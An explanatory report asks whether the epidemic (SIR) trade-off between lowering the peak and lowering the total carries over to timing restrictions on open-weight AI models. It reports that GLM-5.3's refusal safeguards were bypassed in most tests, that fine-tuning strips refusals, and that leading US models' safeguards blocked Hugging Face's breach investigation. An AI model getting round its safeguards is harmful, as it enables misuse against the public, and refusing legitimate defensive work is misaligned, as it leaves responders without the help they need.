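# When to restrict open-weight AI models: does the epidemic trade-off between peak and total size apply to misuse?

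## Open weights, misuse and the epidemic comparison

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France publish such models. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the most capable closed ones by less than a year. The estimate comes from the International AI Safety Report, a review that the British government commissioned.

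Most of the debate about open-weight models concerns whether to restrict access to them, but epidemiology may help with the question of when. In the standard epidemic model, the best time to start a short intervention is later for reducing total infections than for lowering the peak. Misuse of an AI model may also spread by contact, as people copy one another and share tools. If it does, the timing of a restriction might involve the same trade-off.

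### What publishing the weights changes

An AI model consists mainly of code, which lays out its structure, and weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that training is expensive. The weights hold the result of that training, so anyone else who obtains them gets it without paying for the computing.

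The term "open-weight" implies less than "open-source". An open-source release should also give outsiders enough code and information to study how the developer made the model, although Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that researchers still dispute how much of the training process that includes. Many releases that developers call open leave out the training data, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because a misuser (a person or group that uses a model to cause harm) only needs to run and alter the model.

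Open-weight models differ in an important way from hosted services such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the weights stay on computers that the developer controls and users send in requests and get answers back. The developer of a hosted service can watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Users of an open-weight model may run it on their own hardware, on rented cloud computers or through a company that specialises in hosting models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observe that by default the developer does not see any of this use. A developer could arrange some monitoring with specialised hosts, since they know which models they are running, but nobody can arrange it for models run on private machines.

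Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, and anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) until it stops refusing. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) makes this point in *Public Safety*, while acknowledging that people also get around the safeguards of closed models. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it can be large. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. However, the comparison comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

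Publication is also irreversible. A developer can ask the sites that distribute a model to take it down, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models come with "no undo button". In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models.

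Legal terms and limits on who may download do not fill the gap. Meta's licence for its open-weight models forbids military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Kapoor and colleagues say Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 showed that download limits are hard to enforce, and note that users can share weights over peer-to-peer networks without a central site.

Not everyone who can download an open-weight model can use it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum memory for running that model at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Skill is also a barrier. So although the copies are permanent from the first day, the number of people able to use them may start small.

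### Restrictions before and after release

In this report, a restriction is any measure that limits access to weights. It can come before release, as a delay or staged access for chosen users, or after release, as a takedown or a ban on hosting or use.

Z.ai restricted access to GLM-5.3 before releasing it openly. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The model had also become much better at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks on real flaws, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4, against 24.4 for the previous version. "We are therefore taking a staged approach to release," the company wrote in a post quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Selected security partners were to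 evaluate the model first, in controlled settings. The weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August. Those two weeks were a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

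A temporary delay is the mildest restriction of this sort. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not release their weights and require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

Banning a model from one site after release can give users a reason, and a deadline, to copy it elsewhere. This happened with Civitai, a website where people share models that generate images. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models made to depict real people and gave uploaders a short period before it removed their files. Users had already begun to organise. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they coordinated on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models from Civitai and uploaded them again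 to Hugging Face. Hundreds of members were still finding and re-uploading removed models when the article appeared.

Before release, a developer's decision to restrict a model applies to everyone, because no outside copies exist. After release, a restriction can only target the channels through which people get or run the model. Some of these channels are large and easy to find. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, but not facilities abroad.

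### Three kinds of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues survey seven kinds of misuse that people attribute to open models, including disinformation, scams and bioweapons. Three broader groups are enough for deciding when to restrict models, and they differ so much that an answer for one may not hold for the others.

Sexual deepfakes are fabricated sexual images or videos of real people, made without their consent. Many people can make them, and the harm falls on one victim at a time.

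Fraud and cybercrime cover scams, impersonation and hacking. In August 2026 the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Defenders use open models too. After a breach that summer, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because the safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests for help.

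Attempts at mass harm are attempts to kill or injure very many people, above all with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Few people would try, but a single success would be a catastrophe. Even so, the essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the harm that models with CBRN capabilities could do against the benefits of open weights for AI safety research and public awareness of AI. It presents these benefits as a way to reduce the risk that extremely powerful AI systems escape human control, a danger it ranks even higher.

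The aim of a restriction therefore depends on the type of misuse. For deepfakes, the obvious aim is to reduce the total number of victims. For fraud and cybercrime, the peak matters too, because banks, police and security teams can handle only so many cases at once. For mass harm, the aim is to lower the chance that anyone succeeds at all, so neither the total nor the peak is very informative.

Researchers disagree about how much open weights add to any of these dangers. Kapoor and colleagues call this addition "marginal risk", meaning the increase in harm from intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. In February 2024 they judged the research insufficient to measure it for most kinds of misuse. The evidence of marginal risk in cybercrime has since become stronger. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly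 increase what malicious actors can do, and a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### The SIR model in outline

The standard epidemic model, SIR, divides a population into three groups: susceptible people, who have not had the disease and can catch it; infected people, who have it and can pass it on; and recovered people, who no longer spread it and cannot catch it again. Susceptible people become infected through contact with infected people, and after a while they recover.

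The number of new infections therefore depends on both how many people are infectious and how many are still susceptible. Early on, many people are susceptible, so the epidemic grows. As it grows, fewer susceptible people remain, more contacts are with people who are already immune, and the epidemic eventually shrinks.

The basic reproduction number, or R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. Suppose that R0 is 3 in a town of 10,000, and that the disease arrives with a single case. That case infects three people, they infect about nine, and so on. Once only a third of the town is still susceptible, two of every three contacts that would have passed on the disease come to nothing, and each case infects just one other person on average. The remaining two thirds, about 6,700 people, mark the herd-immunity threshold: the immune share of the population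 above which infections fall without any intervention. (People who are currently infected count towards it, since they cannot catch the disease a second time.)

At the threshold, the number of people infected begins to fall, but new infections continue. According to the model's standard equations, about 3,000 people in this town, or 30% of the population, are infected at that moment. This is the peak prevalence, the largest share infected at any one time. Those 3,000 go on to infect others, fewer than one each on average, and by the end about 9,400 people have had the disease. The final size, the share of the population infected over the whole epidemic, is thus 94%. The roughly 2,700 infections that occur after the threshold are the overshoot.

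A measure can change an epidemic's peak much more than its final size, or the reverse. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2020) studies an epidemic with COVID-19-like parameters that would peak at about 30% of the population if left alone. A well-timed 28-day intervention brings that peak under 15%. This is a one-shot intervention, meaning a temporary one that nobody can prolong or repeat. *Analytical estimation of maximum fraction of infected individuals with one-shot non-pharmaceutical intervention* (2021) treats it as one of the simplest schemes available. Timing matters most for this kind of intervention because there is no second attempt.

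### The question

In an SIR model of AI misuse, the susceptible are people who might take up a given misuse, the infected are those who currently practise it, and the recovered are those who have given it up for good. "Infection" is then imitation, in which someone takes up a misuse because of contact with a person who already practises it. People may also start without such contact, for example after reading a news report or searching for a tool. The basic SIR model does not include this independent uptake.

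If misuse spreads from person to person, does the best time to restrict an open-weight model depend on whether the goal is to lower the peak of misuse or reduce its total?

The comparison is awkward because health authorities choose when to intervene in an epidemic that is already under way. The nearest counterpart for open-weight models is a restriction after release, which existing copies of the weights undermine. Delaying release restricts access much more effectively, but it happens before the first case of misuse, so it doesn't involve choosing when to intervene once misuse is under way.

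Epidemiologists have studied in detail how the timing of an intervention affects outbreaks of disease. Writers on open-weight models have concentrated on what the models can do, how well their safeguards hold and who gains from access. The two literatures barely overlap, and no published model appears to apply the SIR timing result to the release of AI weights. Each step in the argument from epidemics to open weights is therefore an inference that needs its own support.

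There are three views on when to restrict open-weight models. The first is that misuse behaves like an epidemic, so whoever imposes a restriction must first choose between a lower peak and a smaller total, then time the restriction accordingly. The second is that restriction should come as early as possible, preferably before release, because even a few weeks let defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The third disagrees with both, holding that restriction mostly delays defenders and ordinary users, while determined misusers switch to another model or route that gives them a comparable capability.

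## Why the timing of a short intervention affects the peak and the total differently

In the SIR model of epidemics, a short intervention should start earlier to lower the peak and later to lower the total. The argument for timing AI restrictions the same way rests on the view that misuse behaves like an epidemic. The timing advice follows from three short equations, and working through them shows which assumptions it depends on.

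### The equations

Let S, I and R be the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected and recovered, so that S + I + R = 1. Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021), in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, write the standard model as:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The product SI represents contact between susceptible and infected people. The number β (beta) measures how readily that contact passes on the disease, and γ (gamma) measures how fast people recover. Dividing β by γ gives R0. Each case infects R0 × S others on average, so the infected share stops growing when S falls to 1/R0. The herd-immunity threshold is therefore 1 − 1/R0.

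Dividing the second equation by the first removes time from the problem:

dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0 × S)

Integrating this gives a quantity that stays constant while the epidemic runs without intervention (ln is the natural logarithm):

I + S − ln(S)/R0 = constant

The susceptible share then determines the infected share, whatever the date. When a new disease starts, nearly everyone is susceptible (S ≈ 1) and almost nobody is infected (I ≈ 0), so the constant is 1.

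Both of the numbers that matter here come out of this one line. The peak occurs when S = 1/R0, and putting that value in gives:

peak prevalence = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

The epidemic is over when I = 0. If z is the final size, then S = 1 − z at the end, and the same line becomes:

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

You can't rearrange this into a simple formula for z, but you can find z by trying values until the two sides agree. For R0 = 3 the formulas give a peak of 30% and a total of 94%, as in the town of 10,000 described earlier. For R0 = 2 they give a peak of 15.3% and a total of 79.7%.

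### Where the overshoot comes from

With R0 = 2, the herd-immunity threshold is 50%, but the epidemic eventually infects almost 80% of the population. Prevalence peaks at the threshold because new infections exactly balance recoveries there, and 15.3% of the population is infectious at that point. Each of these people infects fewer than one other on average, but the chains of infection they start reach another 29.7% of the population before dying out, or nearly two people for every one who was infectious at the threshold.

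The size of the overshoot depends on how many people are infectious when the population crosses the threshold. An intervention that removes most of them at that moment also removes most of the overshoot. But no temporary measure can hold the total below the threshold if the disease remains afterwards. With R0 = 2 and fewer than half the population immune, each remaining case infects more than one other person, and a new wave begins.

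(This requires immunity that lasts, since otherwise the supply of susceptible people refills and no threshold stays crossed.)

### A worked example

The figures in this example come from the formulas above, not from a published result. The example assumes R0 = 2 and an intervention that stops all transmission. The authorities keep it in place until almost nobody is infectious, then lift it completely. A few infections remain, or travellers bring the disease back, so a second wave is possible. This extreme case keeps the arithmetic simple, but the intervention is not very short, because bringing prevalence down from 7.7% to 0.01% takes between six and seven infectious periods.

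During the intervention nobody catches the disease, so S does not change, while I falls to nearly zero. When the intervention ends, the epidemic restarts from the same S with a new constant, S − ln(S)/2.

If the intervention starts when 17% of people have caught the disease, S is 0.83 and ln(0.83) is −0.1863. The infected share at the start is 1 − 0.83 − 0.1863/2 = 0.0768, or 7.7%. The new constant is 0.83 + 0.1863/2 = 0.9232. The second wave peaks when S reaches 0.5, at a height of 0.9232 − (1 + ln 2)/2 = 0.9232 − 0.8466 = 0.0766, which is also 7.7%. It ends when I = 0 and S − ln(S)/2 = 0.9232 again, which happens at S = 0.272. About 73% of the population has then had the disease.

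The same steps for other starting points give this table.

| Share who have caught the disease when the intervention starts | Infected at the start | Peak of the second wave | Highest prevalence overall | Total infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | – | 15.3% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 79% |
| 17% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 73% |
| 30% | 12.2% | 3.2% | 12.2% | 66% |
| 50% | 15.3% | none | 15.3% | 50% |
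| 65% | 12.5% | none | 15.3% | 65% |

Starting at 1% delays the epidemic but barely changes it, because nearly everyone is still susceptible when the measure ends. Starting at 17% halves the peak but lowers the total by only seven percentage points. Starting at 50% does not lower the peak, which has just occurred, but it eliminates the overshoot.

If the intervention starts before the threshold, the infected share when it starts and the peak of the second wave add up to 15.3%, the peak of the epidemic without intervention. The infected share is 1 minus the new constant, and the second peak is the new constant minus 0.8466, so the constant cancels when they are added. The higher of the two is as low as possible when they are equal, at half of 15.3%. Minimising the peak therefore means splitting one large wave into two with equal peaks, while minimising the total means preventing a second wave.

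The table also shows that the trade-off exists during only part of the epidemic. Up to 17%, waiting improves both outcomes. Between 17% and 50%, waiting makes the peak worse and the total better. After 50%, waiting makes the total worse and can no longer affect the peak. In a numerical solution of the equations, the epidemic takes about two infectious periods to go from 17% to 50%. If people are infectious for two weeks, the best intervention dates for the peak and the total are roughly a month apart.

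### Weaker interventions and separate communities

Real measures don't stop all transmission or last until the disease has almost gone. Di Lauro and colleagues describe an intervention by its strength c, the fraction of transmission it prevents, and its duration D, in multiples of the typical infectious period. It begins when the share of people who have ever caught the disease passes a chosen level. Their main example has R0 = 2.5, c = 0.8 and D = 2, so the measure prevents four of every five transmissions for two infectious periods, effectively lowering R0 to 0.5 during that time.

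They judge it by the final size, the peak prevalence and the average time of infection among those who catch the disease. A later average time is useful if treatments, testing or hospital capacity are improving in the meantime.

A measure meant to delay infections should begin at the first sign of transmission. One meant to lower the peak should begin when current prevalence equals the prevalence the rebound will reach, which happens once the epidemic is well established but still well short of its height. The total number of infections keeps falling as the start moves later, until about 60% of the population has caught the disease. That is close to where the uncontrolled epidemic would peak, since the herd-immunity threshold for R0 = 2.5 is 60%. If the measure were perfect and long, the formulas above put the best start for lowering the peak much earlier, when about 21% have caught the disease.

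A short intervention meant to lower the total should start late, because it works by blocking transmissions and blocks the most when the number of infectious people is highest. An intervention that stops all transmission should begin exactly at the peak, but one that stops only some should begin somewhat earlier, because susceptible people continue to catch the disease while it is in force.

School closures during the 2009 influenza pandemic provide a rough natural comparison. Many schools outside Mexico closed after their first case. When they reopened and the virus returned, almost as many pupils were susceptible as before, so closing had mostly delayed the outbreak. In the UK, the summer holidays fell in the middle of the epidemic, and Di Lauro and colleagues cite evidence that the break split it into two smaller peaks and significantly reduced the total number of infections.

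They also consider a population that does not mix evenly. It consists of nine communities in a line, each exchanging some infections with its neighbours but spreading most of them internally, so the epidemic reaches them at different times. They ran the model on 100 such populations with randomly chosen contact rates and compared three rules for when to intervene. Under the first, each community acted when its own infections passed a set level. Under the other two, all nine acted together, either when the first community passed that level or when the overall average did.

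Communities reduced the total much more by acting separately than by acting simultaneously, because a simultaneous measure came too late for some and too early for others. In one simulated population, about 75% caught the disease without intervention. The total fell to 63% when each community imposed the measure for two infectious periods after 40% of its own members had caught the disease, and to 44% when the measure lasted ten infectious periods. Delay was the exception, because most of it came from a quick response in the community where the disease first appeared.

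The order of the best starting times is more certain than their exact dates. Di Lauro and colleagues assume that people within a community are much alike and that they change their behaviour as soon as a measure starts or stops. If some people have far more contacts than others, herd immunity may arrive sooner, which would also make the best starting times earlier.

### The best possible intervention, and the price of missing the date

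Di Lauro and colleagues take the strength of the measure as given and ask when to start it. Morris, Rossine and colleagues, in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, let the strength vary from day to day and ask which pattern lowers the peak most for a given duration. They prove that exactly one pattern is best, and they call it "maintain, then suppress".

In the maintaining phase, the authorities restrict contact just enough that each case infects one other person. The infected share stays level while the supply of susceptible people shrinks. In the suppressing phase, they stop all transmission, and the infected share falls as people recover. After the intervention ends, the second wave peaks at the same level at which the authorities held the first. A longer intervention should start earlier and spend more of its time in the maintaining phase, and it achieves a lower peak.

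Nobody could adjust a whole society's contacts this finely. However, a measure of constant strictness does almost as well if its strength and starting date are right, because its effect changes without adjustment as susceptible people run out and each case infects fewer others. Full suppression from the first day does about as well for short interventions, but soon stops improving with length. Morris and colleagues derive a limit for full suppression of half the uncontrolled peak, which is the 7.7% in the worked example with R0 = 2.

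The 28-day intervention described earlier brings a peak of 30% under 15% only if it starts on the right date. If it starts one week late, the peak is barely lower than with no intervention. Starting a week early also makes the intervention less effective at lowering the peak, but the loss is smaller.

The worked example shows why starting late raises the peak more than starting early. When a perfect measure starts late, the highest prevalence is the infected share on the day it starts. When it starts early, the highest prevalence comes in the second wave and equals 15.3% minus the infected share on the starting day. Each day of error therefore raises the peak by the amount prevalence grows that day, and around the best date that growth is still accelerating. By numerical integration, starting one infectious period too early gives a peak of about 11.8%, and starting one infectious period too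 late gives about 12.8%. This gap is modest, but with the higher R0 of 3 that Morris and colleagues use, the epidemic is steeper and the penalty for lateness is larger.

Intervening too early also delays the peak, which leaves time to notice the mistake and correct it, whereas after an intervention that starts too late, the peak comes at once, before hospitals can prepare. Since officials never know the exact number of infected people, and since measures tend to start late rather than early, Morris and colleagues advise acting early, even though their optimum is not the earliest possible date.

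### What happened in 1918

The closest thing to a test comes from American cities during the deadly second wave of influenza in autumn 1918. They closed schools, theatres and churches and banned gatherings, but differed in how quickly they acted and how long they kept the measures in place. Researchers have compared the cities' death rates as a proxy for infections, which nobody counted.

Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, fitted an epidemic model to weekly deaths in 16 cities. They estimated that the measures reduced total mortality by perhaps 10% to 30%, and noted that theory predicts such a moderate effect when measures are temporary. In the most successful cities, including San Francisco and St. Louis, the measures cut transmission by up to 30% to 50%.

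Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007) also looked at the peak. According to their abstract, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *public health interventions during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007), cities that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about 50% lower than those that did not, but total excess mortality only about 20% lower. The statistical evidence for the difference in total mortality was weaker.

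*Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2022) extended the data to 46 cities and found a similar halving of the peak where measures were both fast and strict. It estimated a 24% to 34% reduction in total excess mortality and suggested that a smaller overshoot may explain the reduction.

Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, is more sceptical that the measures reduced total deaths. Cities with many deaths had more reason to act, which could hide the benefit of acting. To get round this, he used each city's distance from Boston, where the second wave began, to predict how long its measures lasted, since cities further away had more warning. A typical increase in duration lowered the ratio of peak to average deaths by about a quarter, but lowered overall deaths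 by only about 8%, an effect he could not distinguish statistically from zero. Each type of measure lasted only about a month on average, and Barro raises the possibility that they mostly delayed deaths.

These studies disagree about how much the measures reduced total deaths, but in all three that measured the peak, the peak fell more than the total. The SIR model predicts this for temporary measures. In the worked example, the intervention that halves the peak reduces the total by about 9%.

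The historical evidence is much weaker for the other half of the result, that a later start is better for the total. Di Lauro and colleagues cite Bootsma and Ferguson for the observation that some cities which acted later had fewer deaths. But in their abstract, Bootsma and Ferguson emphasise that many measures achieved little because cities introduced them too late and lifted them too early. Markel and colleagues, in *Nonpharmaceutical interventions implemented by US cities during the 1918-1919 influenza pandemic* (2007), studied 43 cities and found that acting sooner and keeping measures longer were each modestly correlated with lower total mortality.

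This need not contradict the model. "Early" in these studies means earlier than other cities, many of which may have acted after the best date for either goal. Cities that acted quickly also often kept their measures in place for longer, and a longer intervention should start earlier. Geography also confounds the comparison, because these cities tended to be further west, where the virus arrived later and may have been weaker. Correia and colleagues found that their results held after controlling for longitude and arrival date, but Bootsma and Ferguson themselves thought that causality "will never be proven", because cities nearly always introduced measures as cases rose and relaxed them after the peak.

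### Covid-19 and the belief that people would tire

In March 2020, British advisers' reasoning was close to the SIR result. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* quotes the official pandemic inquiry on their advice. Until the middle of the month, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended delaying restrictions until closer to the peak. They thought the public might tire of measures that began too soon and went on too long, so in effect they treated a lockdown as something the country could do only once.

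The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* concluded in November 2025 that the government acted too late. According to the report, a lockdown one week before 23 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The government's advisers had also underestimated how soon the epidemic could overwhelm hospitals. The inquiry adds that earlier, milder restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

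The figure of 23,000 comes from modelling, and critics dispute it. A commentary in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and calls the inquiry's estimate "simply not credible". An average over many lockdowns in many countries does not show how much difference one week made in a country where cases were growing exponentially. Still, the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people would otherwise have behaved.

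It also covers only deaths up to 1 July 2020. BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry does not suggest the UK's overall toll of 227,000 would have been lower. So the finding does not refute the claim that an early, short measure mainly delays infections, but it calls into question whether delay was worth so little. Vaccination began in December 2020, and anyone whose infection was delayed until after their vaccination would have had some protection. The average time of infection therefore matters more than it does in a model where nothing improves over time.

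Northern Ireland provided a small example of rebound in the autumn. It extended its restrictions by a week, let them lapse for a week and then reimposed them for two. The inquiry associates the lapse with a 25% rise in cases.

### Measures that can last

The reasons for waiting all depend on what happens when a measure ends. If it stays in place, there is no rebound to plan for, and each day of delay only lets more people catch the disease. Di Lauro and colleagues propose that policymakers ask whether they would keep the measure in place if infections were still at or above their current level and would increase if it were lifted. Delaying the measure until the best moment makes sense only if the answer is no.

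A mild measure that lasts can do better than a drastic one that is short. In the example with R0 = 2, a measure that prevents a quarter of transmissions throughout the epidemic effectively reduces R0 to 1.5, which gives a peak of 6.3% and a total of 58%. A perfectly timed, complete halt to transmission gives a higher peak, 7.7%, and a much higher total, 73%. Only the complete halt that starts at 50% produces a smaller total than the mild measure, and it does not lower the peak. The authorities can lift the mild measure once the epidemic has run its course without causing another wave, because 58% of the population is then immune, which is above the 50% threshold.

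This advantage shrinks as R0 rises. With R0 = 3, Morris and colleagues find that a perfectly timed short intervention beats a permanent 25% reduction in transmission, but that the permanent reduction works better if the timing is even slightly off. They recommend combining the two, because the permanent measure slows the epidemic's growth, so mistiming the short one does less harm.

The choice between a lower peak and a smaller total therefore arises only for measures that someone must eventually lift or that will stop working on their own. If a developer can and will keep a model's weights private permanently, the SIR result gives it no reason to publish first and restrict later.

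## The case that misuse behaves like an epidemic and the trade-off holds

A restriction on a model that is already public tends to weaken as copies spread and other developers release equally capable models. It therefore resembles a short lockdown more than a permanent one. If misuse also spreads from person to person, whoever imposes the restriction may have to choose between a lower peak and a smaller total.

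Nobody appears to have published this view in full, so the version here is a reconstruction. The closest model in the AI literature is *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), which applies the SIR equations with AI models as the hosts, rather than the people who misuse them. Models become contaminated when developers train them on AI-generated data and recover when developers retrain them.

### Ideas as infections

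In 1964, Goffman and Newill argued in *Nature* that ideas spread the way diseases do. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (Hébert-Dufresne, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) quotes their example of psychoanalysis, in which Freud was a host and his writing carried the infection as a mosquito carries malaria. Jung may have acquired resistance, and Vienna's doctors were perhaps immune from the start. In *Communication and Epidemic Processes* (1967), Goffman and Newill extended the claim to any process that transmits information within a population.

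*Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes a model of a scientific field in which infection passes through papers. A scientist reads an infectious paper and after a while publishes another, which may infect other scientists. Misuse of open-weight models could spread in a similar way, through guides and modified models. "Contact" would then include downloading a file that a misuser has posted, even if the two people never meet.

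Daley and Kendall, in *Epidemics and Rumours*, soon warned that models of this kind may not behave as the analogy with epidemics suggests, even in broad outline. Their behaviour depends on why people start and stop taking part. In Daley and Kendall's model, people may stop spreading a rumour when they meet others who already know it. Sick people still recover during a lockdown, but if misusers lose interest only through contact with other misusers, a restriction that cuts contact will also keep them active for longer.

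The analogy has had some success with real data. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues fitted epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organise difficult calculations. They counted authors who used the diagrams in the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Historical records showed that in the early years physicists almost always learned the technique through personal contact. The average estimates of R0 were about 7 for the United States, 17 for Japan and 6 for the Soviet Union. These values are high partly because physicists who learned the technique kept using it for years.

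This supports the idea that a skill that takes practice can spread by contact, at a rate an epidemic model can describe. But the simple SIR model fitted the American data less well than a version that added sceptics and a learning period. The data also end while the number of users was still rising, so they cannot show whether the model can accurately predict a decline.

### Two ways to map the model onto misuse

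The more obvious way to apply the epidemic model is to treat misusers as the infected. The susceptible are then a small part of the public, since most people would not run a scam or make a sexual deepfake however easy it became. A final size of 80% therefore means 80% of the people who might be willing to do such things, not 80% of everyone. Bettencourt and colleagues show that people who reject an idea slow its spread, as recovered people slow a disease.

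Bettencourt and colleagues split the transmission rate, β, into how often people meet someone who has adopted the idea and how likely each meeting is to convert them. For misuse, the meetings could take place in online groups or schools. In *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, describes offenders who compete to create more lifelike and extreme material. Fake sexual images of children often come from their classmates and can circulate in schools, according to *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Newcomers could learn from misusers in either setting, but neither observation establishes that they do.

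A restriction on downloads lowers the second part of β by making it harder for a newcomer who hears about a misuse to get the model. It does little about existing misusers, who keep their copies. Interventions in the SIR model have the same limit, since they prevent new infections but cure nobody. The more serious problem is that a misuser can pass on the weights along with the instructions.

Misusers "recover" when they stop for good, perhaps because the police arrest them, they lose interest or better defences make the misuse unprofitable. The analogy is weakest here. Bettencourt and colleagues note that people have no immune system that clears out ideas, and that someone can return to an idea whenever it becomes useful again.

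The other mapping treats the targets as the infected. It works best for computers with an unpatched security flaw. An attacker compromises one machine and uses it to attack others, until the owners clean their machines and install a patch. *The Rules of Contagion* (2020), a book by an analyst of disease outbreaks, lists malware among the things that spread in outbreaks. The reconstruction extends this idea to attacks that use open-weight models.

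| SIR term | Misusers as the infected | Machines as the infected |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | People who might take up the misuse | Machines with an unrepaired flaw |
| Contact | Learning from a misuser or getting a tool from one | An attack from a compromised machine |
| Infected | People who currently practise the misuse | Compromised machines that attack others |
| Recovered | People who have stopped for good | Clean machines with a patch |

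Immunity is much clearer for machines than for people. A working patch closes a flaw permanently, whereas a person who has given up fraud may start again. But the patch gives immunity only to that flaw, so each new flaw begins a new epidemic in which nearly every machine running the software is susceptible.

This mapping also requires victims to pass the attack on. That happens with self-spreading programs and with hijacked email accounts that send fraudulent messages to the owner's contacts. A person shown in a deepfake does not pass the attack on and does not become immune to further attacks. NCMEC reports that offenders use AI to make new abuse images of children who are already known victims. For deepfakes, then, only the mapping that treats misusers as the infected is plausible.

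Neither mapping suits attempts at mass harm, since the SIR model describes averages over many people and very few would try.

### What the view recommends

Suppose that 10,000 people might take up a misuse, that R0 is 2, and that a restriction stops all new uptake until almost nobody is active. As in the earlier worked example, a restriction that starts after the first 100 people have taken up the misuse mostly postpones it, and about 7,900 people eventually take part. Starting after 1,700 halves the peak, to about 770 people active at once. Starting after 5,000 keeps the total at 5,000 but is too late to lower the peak. Compared with acting at 100, waiting until 5,000 prevents 2,900 people from ever taking up the misuse, but 4,900 more people start before the restriction does, and their victims suffer sooner.

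Di Lauro and colleagues advise authorities to hold a brief measure "in reserve" until it will have its greatest effect, unless better treatments or other measures are on the way. That exception matters most for computers. In an epidemic without a vaccine, people become immune by catching the disease, but owners can patch their machines before anyone attacks them, which works like vaccination. Patching during a restriction reduces the number of vulnerable machines without any harm, so the reason for waiting becomes much weaker. Waiting makes sense only if owners mostly install patches after an attack. The computer mapping therefore has both the clearest form of immunity and the strongest reason to act early.

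A high R0 also limits how much a well-timed restriction can lower the total. The American estimate for Feynman diagrams is an R0 of 6.8. Ignoring newcomers to the field, the formulas for a closed population give a herd-immunity threshold of 85% and a final size of nearly 100%, so the overshoot is only 15 percentage points, compared with 30 for an R0 of 2. Since a temporary restriction cannot hold the total below the threshold, it can reduce the total by at most half as much as in the example with 10,000 people. It could still lower the peak from 57% to 28% in the ideal case.

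Misusers also form separate groups by language, platform and type of misuse, and a practice may be fading in one group while just beginning in another. Di Lauro and colleagues found that separate interventions, timed to each community, reduce an epidemic's total size much more than simultaneous ones. Action against individual forums could follow this approach, but a general ban on a model's weights could not, because it starts everywhere at once.

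### Why the peak matters

The peak matters separately from the total because cases have to wait when they arrive faster than they can be handled. Suppose a police team can deal with 100 cases a week. If 1,000 cases arrive evenly over ten weeks, the team can handle each one promptly. If they all arrive within two weeks, 800 are still waiting at the end of that time, and the last will wait another eight weeks. In the meantime, evidence may disappear and offenders may find new victims.

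If each active misuser produces cases at a steady rate, the number of active misusers is a reasonable guide to this workload. The SIR peak then corresponds to the busiest period for responders.

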